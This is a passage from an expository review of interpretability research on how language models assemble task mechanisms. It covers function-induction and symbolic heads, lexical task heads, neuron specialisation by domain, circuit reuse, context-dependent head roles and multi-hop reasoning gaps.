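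The same six heads matter in other tasks. Ye and colleagues tested addition with an offset of two, multiple-choice questions in which the model must give the letter after the correct one, a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter two places (c becomes e), and addition in base 8. In all four, replacing the heads' outputs lowered accuracy and made the model give the unaltered task's answer more often. The model still got some of the multiple-choice and cipher answers right, so other parts of it must contribute to those two tasks.

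Base 8 also exposed a weakness. It has no digits 8 or 9, so 5+6 is written 13, meaning one eight and three units. Some sums look the same as in ordinary arithmetic, while others need a correction:

| Type of sum | Base-8 example | Ordinary answer | Model adjusted the digits correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units add up to less than 8 | 60+16=76 | 76 | 93 of 100 |
| Units add up to 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | 48 | 16 of 100 |
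| Units add up to 10 or more | 25+16=43 | 41 | 14 of 100 |

The model usually gave the ordinary answer unchanged, which is correct only in the first row. It had picked up a tendency to add two but hadn't reliably learned when to. Its overall score on base-8 addition would therefore depend heavily on how many sums needed no correction, and it could score respectably without having learned the method.

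The function-induction heads look hard assembled, since disabling them causes the same kind of error in arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and ciphers. The whole performance looks more like recombination, because the heads work with addition in one task and with knowledge of school subjects in another. However, the main test on the other tasks was disabling the heads, which doesn't show how they connect to whatever produces the draft answer. If the heads can modify any draft already in the residual stream, the model needs no new connections, and a fixed two-stage arrangement would explain all the results.

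Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the Llama-2 model, none of the function-induction heads were among those Todd and colleagues had identified. They are in much later layers (29 to 31), perhaps because the model must first produce a draft. Models therefore have more than one mechanism for carrying a task from examples to a new question.

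### Rules over variables

The word sequences "lamp river lamp" and "cloud fork cloud" have no words in common, but they share a pattern, ABA. Given these two and then "stone glove", a model should answer "stone". It can't find the answer by matching words to the examples, because neither "stone" nor "glove" appears in them. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B on this pattern and on ABB, using random tokens so that the model couldn't rely on associations between words. With two examples, the model was right 95% of the time.

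They found three groups of heads. Heads in the early layers compare the last word of each example with the words before it and represent the position of the word it matches, largely ignoring what the word is. This position works like a variable, A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier examples to predict which variable comes next. Heads in the later layers find the word that variable stands for in the unfinished sequence, turning A into "stone".

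To test whether the middle heads carried a variable or the word itself, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same correct answer. One prompt follows ABA and ends with "stone glove", while the other follows ABB and ends with "glove stone", so the answer to both is "stone". If the heads carried the word, copying their activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If they carried the variable B, the model should switch to "glove", the second word of the unfinished sequence. The effects matched the second prediction, at the expected layers and positions. When the researchers disabled the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to nearly zero. When they instead disabled the least important heads from the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to do the same damage.

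The middle heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across the model, a head's importance for this step correlated at only 0.13 with its score as an induction head, but at 0.82 with its contribution to function vectors. So for this kind of task, a function vector may contain a prediction about which variable comes next.

Yang and colleagues see their results as evidence that language models process symbols, and as evidence against describing the models as approximate retrieval. The experiments rule out recall of particular sequences. But the variables were only approximate, since the activity still contained some information about the words, and the experiments covered just two rules. They show that the computation is general within that small family of tasks, but not that the same heads handle other kinds of rule.

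Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of sequence to find out what produces these mechanisms. They tested for the mechanisms by swapping the internal representations of A and B at the last word of the example and checking whether the model switched to the answer under the other rule. In networks that had just learned the task, the swap never worked with 50 different training tokens, worked 5% of the time with 100, and almost always worked with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the success rate to 95%. Networks trained with few tokens also eventually developed the symbolic mechanism if training continued for much longer.

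Varied data seem to matter because they make shortcuts less useful. Li and Webb trained some networks on data in which each token always played the same role, A or B. These networks scored nearly perfectly on new sequences of the same kind, but the swap had almost no effect. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks trained on a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies still answered well. So two networks can do equally well on familiar kinds of sequence even if one has learned a rule and the other has learned which token usually goes where.

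The symbolic mechanism forms during training and then applies to tokens in new combinations, as hard assembly predicts. Networks can implement it in more than one way. The small networks also represented the roles A and B, but they used a transformation resembling a rotation to bring the right token into the output, instead of the later heads found in Llama3-70B. Even networks without attention passed the swap test.

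### The same task from instructions and examples

People can ask for a task in words instead of showing examples, and the form of the request can affect accuracy a good deal. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at naming antonyms varied by a factor of four between prompts that asked for the same thing. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether models nevertheless use the same mechanism for instructions and examples.

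Researchers translated the output of each attention head into words, using the model's own output layer. Some heads produced words like "cities" both for an instruction, "The capital city of Japan is", and for a list of examples, "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". These words describe the task without giving the answer, and the researchers call the heads that produce them lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks, on average 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between the two kinds of prompt. A head could serve several tasks and produce different words in each, such as "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

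Overlap alone doesn't prove that the heads contribute the same thing to both kinds of prompt, so the researchers averaged the heads' activity over one kind of prompt and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Activity from a related question, about Japan's currency, did not have the same effect. Strengthening the lexical task heads also led other heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, to favour the relevant fact.

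These heads were only weakly active in many of the failures, and strengthening their activity corrected some of them. Other failures occurred when the prompt suggested a different task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the heads for naming countries became more active. The model was able to name the producer, but the prompt activated that ability too weakly.

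These results fit a stored mechanism that different prompts activate to different degrees, and they are hard to explain if each wording creates a new organisation. But lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism. Activating them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The criterion for including a head was also loose, since only one of its ten most probable words had to match a list of task descriptions, in at least a tenth of the prompts. And the method can't find representations that don't translate into words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model to perform a task even when the same kind of translation doesn't reveal the answer.

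### Small models and short answers

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Some results carry over to other sizes. Gao and Gao found the same types of head in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to eight billion parameters, although larger models followed the examples more strongly when the examples conflicted with the labels' usual meanings. The function-vector results extend to models with 70 billion parameters. But Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function-vector heads were about equally important only in their smallest model, so the dominant mechanism at one size may matter little at another.

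The tasks are also very short. Most need an answer of one word or token, which a model can produce in a single pass through its layers. Yang, Li and colleagues did test programming, where activating the "Python" heads made a model switch from JavaScript to Python about 90% of the time. This result shows control over the choice of language, but doesn't explain how the model designs a working program. A model could use different mechanisms at different points when it writes hundreds of lines.

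The methods may also favour reusable mechanisms. Activation patching works best with closely matched prompts, and researchers average the results over many similar ones. An organisation that formed for one unusual prompt and never recurred would be hard to detect this way. So although the evidence for stored, reusable mechanisms is strong for the tasks tested, the lack of evidence for soft assembly is a weaker reason to reject it.

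Finally, the tasks are mainly new combinations of familiar parts. A model has seen addition, the alphabet, repeated patterns and capital cities many times in training, even if it has never seen off-by-one addition. When Gao and Gao's labels depended on a property that the models didn't already represent in usable form, the models failed to learn that property from the examples.

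## Do a model's parts keep the same job from task to task?

Hard assembly and recombination both imply that a part keeps the same job from task to task, while soft assembly allows the job to change. An early test compared two tasks that look different but seem to need similar steps.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick studied GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model, on two tasks. The first was to finish sentences like "Anna and Tom met at the station before Anna gave the ticket to", where the right answer is "Tom". The second was to name the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. Both tasks require the model to pick one item out of the text and ignore the others. According to Li and Subramani, the model reused most of the first task's circuit for the second, with 78% of the attention heads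 in common. Merullo and colleagues took this as evidence that the two tasks share an algorithm.

That is what we would expect if training had built a fixed routine for picking items out of a text. But two tasks aren't enough to rule out that the model needs those heads for almost everything. In that case, disabling them would disrupt both tasks even if the tasks used different processes.

### Neurons that specialise by kind of task

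*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands". Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an iron chain floats or sinks, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

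For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer:

score = (activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative) × (sensitivity of the answer to that activity)

A neuron scores highly only if it both detects the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. The researchers summed each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

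The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons that both tasks use by the number that at least one uses. The average was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Within a model, the same number of neurons is selected for each task, so two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks in different domains share about 6%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

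While a model worked on one task, they also set the activity of the neurons selected for another task to what it would have been on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were from different domains.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on other tasks |
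|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The case is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant. The losses are also large partly because this intervention feeds the model misleading information instead of only removing information. When the researchers set the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 6.2, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. The contrast between domains remained, but much of the model's accuracy evidently did not depend on these neurons.

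Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between the three kinds of reasoning depends on the model being able to do the tasks. The grouping might instead have come from the prompts, since the social tasks mention people and the physical tasks mention objects, so the researchers ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2. That model does well on the language tasks, but on most of the reasoning problems it preferred the same answer for both versions of a prompt. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

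This comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the other models and differs from them in many ways. Changing the prompt also rarely changed GPT-2's answer, so there was less for the method to find. As a more direct check, the researchers compared the neuron overlap with four measures of prompt similarity. None of these measures grouped the tasks by domain as well as the neurons did. Tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity, although the effect was much smaller with a measure based on the meaning of whole sentences.

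Han and colleagues claim that this organisation mirrors the human brain, where neuroscientists have found separate networks for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They recorded no brain activity themselves and acknowledge that researchers haven't directly tested many of these tasks on the brain. The match is in how tasks group together, which doesn't establish that models and brains carry them out in the same way. The models specialised even though nothing in their training penalised active neurons. Specialisation can evidently arise, then, without the pressure to save energy by using few neurons at a time, which is a common explanation for it in brains. The researchers suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other.

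Stored mechanisms explain stable specialisation by domain more easily than an organisation that forms afresh for each prompt does. But the experiment identifies which neurons matter without showing what they do, so a neuron that matters for both addition and computer code may or may not contribute the same thing to both.

### Components that serve almost every task

Li and Subramani reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argued that a good account of how a model does a task should meet two conditions. The same parts should recur across examples of the task (consistency), and disabling those parts should damage that task more than disabling another task's parts does (specificity).

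They tested five models with up to four billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of the model's parts that seemed to contribute most to the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that they had selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole components and once with individual MLP neurons:

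| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a single example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's (mean) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific to one task. Disabling the circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as disabling the addition circuit does. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but they leave out nearly all the neurons that matter on any given example.

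There were exceptions in both directions. When the researchers disabled only the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. Disabling the neuron circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom did not change accuracy on that task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One head attended mostly to the very beginning of the text, and the other two attended to whatever words were relevant to the task. These components seem to be general-purpose, which weakens the inference that Merullo and colleagues drew from shared heads, because the circuits for two tasks can share components that the model needs for everything.

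Li and Subramani found the same contrast between components and neurons when they repeated the analysis with a second search method. But the two methods selected different parts for a circuit, and their results differed even more for neurons than for components. Of the neurons that at least one method selected for the same task, only 16% were selected by both. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any particular list of neurons.

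Studying features instead of neurons doesn't seem to remove the trade-off. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that redescribe a model's activity in terms of a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Li and Subramani tried this in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found that the features were about as specific as neurons and somewhat more consistent, but still far less consistent than components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that neurons give as sparse a description as these features do.

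### How both results can be true

Both studies found that neurons are specific to certain tasks, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Li and Subramani found noticeable overlap between the neuron circuits of only two tasks, the easy and hard sets of the same science exam questions. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that related tasks share neurons. The apparent conflict is between the findings about neurons and those about components, and three differences in method help to explain it.

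| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Size of models | 24 to 123 billion parameters | Up to 4 billion parameters |
| Parts studied | Neurons | Components and neurons |
| Share of parts selected | 0.1% | 10% in the main results |
| Combining examples | Sum the scores, then select | Select for each example, then keep the parts that recur |

The size of the parts studied matters because a single MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons. Disabling the whole block removes the neurons for arithmetic along with those for grammar and everything else, even if each neuron serves only one domain.

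The number of parts selected makes this worse. Ten per cent of Gemma-2-2B's components is about 24. For every task studied, the main search method selected an average of 20 to 24 MLP blocks, out of only 26 in the model. Disabling "another task's circuit" therefore meant disabling most of the model's MLP blocks. This unsurprisingly damaged every task, so the damage is weak evidence about whether addition and science questions share a mechanism. The second search method selected more attention heads, and with that method component specificity across the five models rose from 0.7 to 5.4 points, which is still small.

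How modular a model looks also depends on how many neurons are selected. When Han and colleagues kept the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains. When they kept the top 5%, the ratio fell to 1.4. Domain specificity is therefore mainly a property of the neurons that contribute most.

The way a method combines examples can change which neurons it selects. Suppose one neuron contributes 10 units to the right answer in 100 of 1,000 sums and nothing in the others, while a second contributes half a unit in every sum. Their totals are 1,000 and 500, so a method that adds up scores ranks the first neuron higher. A method that requires a neuron to recur in at least half of the examples rejects the first and may keep the second.

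Both sets of findings would make sense if a model had a pool of neurons for arithmetic and used different ones for different problems. Summing over examples would reveal the pool, while comparing single examples would show how little the selections overlap. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might redefine a circuit as something "soft" or "fuzzy" that varies with the input. Despite the name, this would not amount to soft assembly, because each neuron could keep the same job even if the model used a different selection each time. Model size might also contribute to the difference between the findings. The two studies have no model in common, and Li and Subramani note that larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

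Separate searches can also make a shared mechanism look like several specialised ones, as happened with the copying circuits for rare and common tokens. In the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier research found attention heads that contribute to this error and argued that they were largely specific to one relation, such as the one between countries and capitals. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for such heads in Llama-3.1-8B separately for each of 19 relations, then tested each set on the other relations.

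Each search returned a different set of 80 heads, but many heads appeared repeatedly. The researchers measured how far disabling a set of heads undid the effect of the distracting sentence, where 1 is a full correction. A set found by searching on a mixture of relations scored 1.46, slightly more than the relation-specific sets at 1.40. Heads that few of the searches returned scored only 0.08. Relation-specific sets still worked best on their own relation, so the mechanism seems to combine a core of shared heads with some specialised ones.

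### The same facts with a different question

We can know that a part matters to two tasks without knowing whether it does the same job in both. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) come closer to answering this question in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* by keeping the information in the prompt the same and changing only what the model has to do with it.

Each prompt states three facts about arrows between points A, B and C. Suppose the arrows A→B and B→C are present and A→C is absent. The answer is true if the question is whether there is a path from A to C through B, but false if it is whether a direct arrow leads from A to C. The researchers gave the points invented names, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

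They chose three attention heads at increasing depths in each model, H1, H2 and H3, which together contributed to the answer. They also chose a later point in the residual stream. Then they nudged a head's output by a fixed amount in one direction and in the opposite direction, and measured how far a later part moved. If zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the later part's positions after the two nudges, and each nudge has size δ, the influence of head i on part j is:

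Iᵢⱼ = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

In all five models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters), the pattern of influence changed with the question. In the smallest, Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.0107 on the path question to 0.0238 on the direct-arrow question, while H1's influence on H2 went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

The amount of change varied considerably between models. If the influences among the three heads are treated as the coordinates of a vector, the angle it turns when the question changes shows how much their proportions shift. That angle was 31 degrees in Qwen3-14B but less than one degree in Gemma-2-9B. The proportions therefore barely changed in Gemma, although H2's influence on H3 grew.

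### Switching the task from inside

Changing the question changes both the task and the text that the heads process. To separate these effects, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task without changing the prompt. They used a simpler pair of questions in Gemma and Qwen, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. They averaged the difference between the activations that the two questions produced, and added it to the residual stream a little less than a third of the way through the layers. This method is related to function vectors. The prompt still contained the question about Fact 1, but the added activity corresponded to the question about Fact 2.

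Each model gave the answer to the question the researchers had inserted on all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers. The models still answered correctly on the 512 prompts where both questions have the same answer. Random changes of the same size altered none of the 1,024 answers.

The researchers then measured how strongly H2 and H3 respond to each fact, by changing a fact from present to absent and recording how much the head's output changed:

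| Head | Response to Fact 1, before and after the switch | Response to Fact 2, before and after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

In Gemma, head H2 responds to Fact 1 with a strength of 82 when the model is looking for Fact 1, and to Fact 2 with a strength of 83 when it is looking for Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett conclude that a component's role depends on the model's internal state, which is true if H2's role is described as responding to Fact 1. But one short description, "responds to whichever fact the model is looking for", covers both cases. On that description, the head's job stayed the same and only its input changed, which is compatible with hard assembly.

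Other results suggest that much of the change reaches these heads from earlier in the network. The researchers scored every attention head in both models, where 1 means a complete shift from the original fact to the other one. In roughly the last third of the layers after the switch, the median head scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Because the change affects nearly all the later heads, it looks more like they are all receiving different information than like each one is taking on a new role.

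Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weight Patching* that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier parts, even if training didn't store the ability in that component's own weights. They copied weights from a model fine-tuned to follow instructions into the same model before fine-tuning. Early parts seemed to supply the signal for following an instruction, heads in the middle layers gathered and routed it, and later parts turned it into a response.

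H2 and H3 also contribute little to the switch individually, though they are good places to observe it. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either head's output to what it had been before the switch, they reversed between 0.6% and 1.6% of the effect on the answer.

### Does a head affect later parts differently?

A change in what a head passes on is weaker evidence for soft assembly than a change in what the same output does. Mohapatra and Bassett tested the second possibility by predicting H3 from H2. From small nudges to H2, they estimated a response map M, which is a table of numbers that converts a change in H2's output into a change in H3's:

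predicted change in H3 = M × change in H2

They estimated one map with the task switch and one without it. If H2 affected H3 in the same way in both states, the average of the two maps should predict H3 about as well as the map for the current state. Compared with the average map, the map for the current state reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

The result for Gemma is good evidence that H2's effect on H3 depends on the task. For Qwen, the two maps may be nearly the same, or neither may predict H3 well. Either way, one can't treat the result for Gemma as typical of language models. The researchers also tested the maps on the same prompts they used to estimate them, so they have not shown that a map would work on a new prompt.

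In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models on tasks of this kind and asked them whether two particular arrows were both present. If one arrow is absent, the answer is false whether or not the other is present. The researchers nudged H2 as if the other arrow had appeared. H3's squared response was larger when that arrow could affect the answer than when it couldn't, by a factor of 1.4 in Gemma and 1.5 in Qwen.

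This is a dependence on context, but simple fixed machinery has it too. An AND gate in a pocket calculator gives a signal only if both of its inputs are on, so changing one input has an effect only when the other is on. The gate's job is the same in either case. Finding that one part's influence on another varies with the context therefore doesn't distinguish soft assembly from a fixed mechanism whose parts interact.

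The tasks were also closely related, since all of them required the model to look up arrows in a short list. It would be much stronger evidence for soft assembly if the same heads had one role in these tasks and an unrelated one in, say, translating a sentence, because no short description would cover both roles. The experiments didn't test for this.

### Stable neurons and shifting heads

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most researchers misread the evidence about what neurons respond to. For years, they had believed that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which would make it hopeless to look for a single job. The standard example is a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it responds to pointed,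 V-shaped outlines. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes make it less active.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

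The improvement over earlier work is large, but smaller than it may seem. In 2023, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

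Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. One of Cammarata's examples supports the objection: a language neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but someone who knew only about "iy" wouldn't have predicted the last one. The V-shape account does better because it covers cases beyond the cats and cars it had to explain. If many of the 90% are like the "iy" neuron, the figure overstates how stable neurons' jobs are.

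Even if Cammarata is right that neurons are stable, a head's responses can still shift, because where it attends depends on the prompt. Suppose one neuron always fires when Fact 1 is present and another always fires when Fact 2 is present. A head that attends to whichever fact the question asks about would pass on the first neuron's signal for some questions and the second's for others. Its response would shift even though both neurons kept the same job.

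This would be recombination at the level of neurons. But a neuron's label usually describes what makes it fire, and its firing could still have different effects in different contexts. Hindustan Times reports a similar point from Nanda, that a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different significance when it fires together with another neuron.

Mohapatra and Bassett propose an experiment that would help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could break a shared head's activity into features and compare them across tasks. If the head uses different features in each task, and every feature keeps its effect, the model is recombining stable parts. If the same features affect later computation differently in different tasks, and no short description covers those effects, the case for soft assembly becomes much stronger.

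## When a task has several steps, does the model carry them out?

Even if the parts of a model keep the same functions, the model might use them in an order that no person would, or skip a step. For example, when asked when the director of the film *Cape Fear* was born, a person would probably recall the director, Martin Scorsese, and then the year, 1942. A model might do the same, or it might have learned to go straight from the film to the year.

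If f is the first step and g is the second, the whole task is g(f(x)). Here x is the film, f(x) is its director and g(f(x)) is the director's birth year. Processing is compositional if the model computes f(x) on the way to g(f(x)), and direct if it reaches the answer without any detectable trace of f(x). If a model stores the two steps separately and recombines them, its processing should be compositional. Direct processing looks more like retrieval, or like a single mechanism that training built for the whole task.

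### Looking for the middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for the result of the first step in 18 two-step tasks. Some tasks needed facts, such as the capital of the country where a landmark stands. Others asked the model to give a word's opposite in Spanish, French or German, to work out sums such as 2(x + 10), or to drop a word's last letter and spell the rest backwards. Each prompt gave ten examples but didn't describe the task, because naming the two steps might have encouraged the model to carry them out.

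The researchers used the model's output layer to read each layer's vectors as a ranking of tokens. They scored f(x) as one divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. Their main model was Llama 3 with three billion parameters, and they looked only at questions where the model could do each step separately.

The results differed sharply between tasks. When the model had to give a word's opposite in Spanish (bogus → authentic → auténtico), the English opposite became prominent in the middle layers before the Spanish answer did in nearly every example. When the task was to go from a film to its director's birth year, the director almost never appeared. Results differed even between doubling x + 10 and doubling x + 100. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so in most of them the intermediate answer was either clearly present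 or nearly absent. Its presence had little to do with accuracy, and the model reached correct answers with and without it.

To test whether the model uses the English opposite, Khandelwal and Pavlick took activity from a run in which the model gave one word's opposite in German, and copied it into a run in which it gave another word's opposite in Spanish. The original answer's score fell sharply, and the score for the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite rose, although that was not the correct answer in either run. The copied activity must therefore have contained the first word's opposite, which the model then translated into Spanish. But the German answer's score rose by about as much, so the activity also carried something specific to the German run. The effects were smaller in the tasks about products and companies.

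The evidence for direct processing is weaker because it consists of not finding an intermediate answer, and a model can use information that doesn't translate into readable words, as the work on function vectors showed. The analysis also covered only the first token of each answer, and Llama 3 needs more than one token for a year like 1942. The director's identity may matter more for the last digit than for the first few.

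Khandelwal and Pavlick did find something that predicts which process a model uses. A model has one vector for each token it reads, called an embedding, and one for each token it can output, called an unembedding. In some tasks, adding the same fixed vector t to any input's embedding gives a result close to the unembedding of the right answer:

u(answer) ≈ e(x) + t

The researchers estimated t from 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest. The better t fitted, the fainter the trace of the middle step, and the fit accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks (r² = 0.65). The average r² across five models was 0.66. However, the main result rests on only a dozen tasks, and r² fell to 0.30 when the researchers used a different method to read the layers.

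They suggest that a model does in one step whatever it learned to represent well in training, and combines steps only for other tasks. If they are right, we can't tell from a task's wording how many steps it takes a model. For example, going from a film to its director's birth year takes most people two steps but may take Llama only one.

### Two routes to one answer

A model can also use both processes on the same question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They built an approximate copy of the model out of features that are easier to interpret than its neurons, used the copy to form hypotheses, then tested them on the original.

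Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the middle step. But the Dallas features also supported "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

Such direct links can form when a question's subject and its answer often occur together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess the United States simply because many texts mention it alongside her. A correct answer to such a question is poor evidence that the model went through the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose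 subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

The claim that models carry out steps in order is harder to defend for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions with up to four steps and recorded the earliest layer at which the researchers could read out each intermediate result and the final answer. If a model works through the steps in order, the first intermediate result should appear before the answer. It did on two-step questions, but on four-step questions in Llama 3 8B the answer appeared earlier, at layer 4.2 on average, compared with layer 5.6 for the first intermediate result.

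Liu, Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many associated facts at once, including some from late in the chain, and that later attention layers pick out the relevant one. They compare the early recall to intuition. This recall seems to matter more in GPT-J, the weaker of their two models. Disturbing the early activity at the end of the question impaired GPT-J's performance more than disturbing the activity at the question's subject. In Llama 3, disturbing the activity at the subject had a far larger effect.

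But the model may not use an answer as soon as it becomes readable, and the answer doesn't always become readable before the intermediate results. In GPT-J, the answer to four-step questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first intermediate result at layer 5.4. The study shows that a strict sequence of steps doesn't describe every case, but not that models don't take steps.

### Knowing the steps but failing the task

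Models often fail a two-step task even though they can do both steps. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap and measured it in GPT-3. Khandelwal and Pavlick calculate it like this:

gap = problems with every step right but the whole wrong ÷ problems with every step right

Suppose a model is asked about 100 landmarks. For 80 of them, it can name the country and, when asked separately, that country's capital. If it gives the right capital for only 60 of those 80 when asked to go straight from the landmark to the capital, the gap is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The other 20 landmarks don't count, because the model lacked at least one of the facts. The gap therefore isn't an error rate, and it can be small or large however much the model knows.

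| Models compared, on four tasks | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini, a reasoning model | 49% → 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but with diminishing returns, and there was no improvement between the Llama 3 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The largest proportional reduction was in o4-mini, which writes out reasoning before it answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick couldn't tell exactly what caused it because OpenAI's models are proprietary. When they added a short instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the original failures may therefore have come from misidentifying the task shown in the examples. All of these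 models are well behind current ones, so the reasons for the gap are now more interesting than the percentages.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied those reasons in a small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. They taught it every fact individually but used only some of the facts in two-step questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already appeared in other two-step questions, whether or not the first fact had. If the second fact had only appeared by itself, the model almost always failed.

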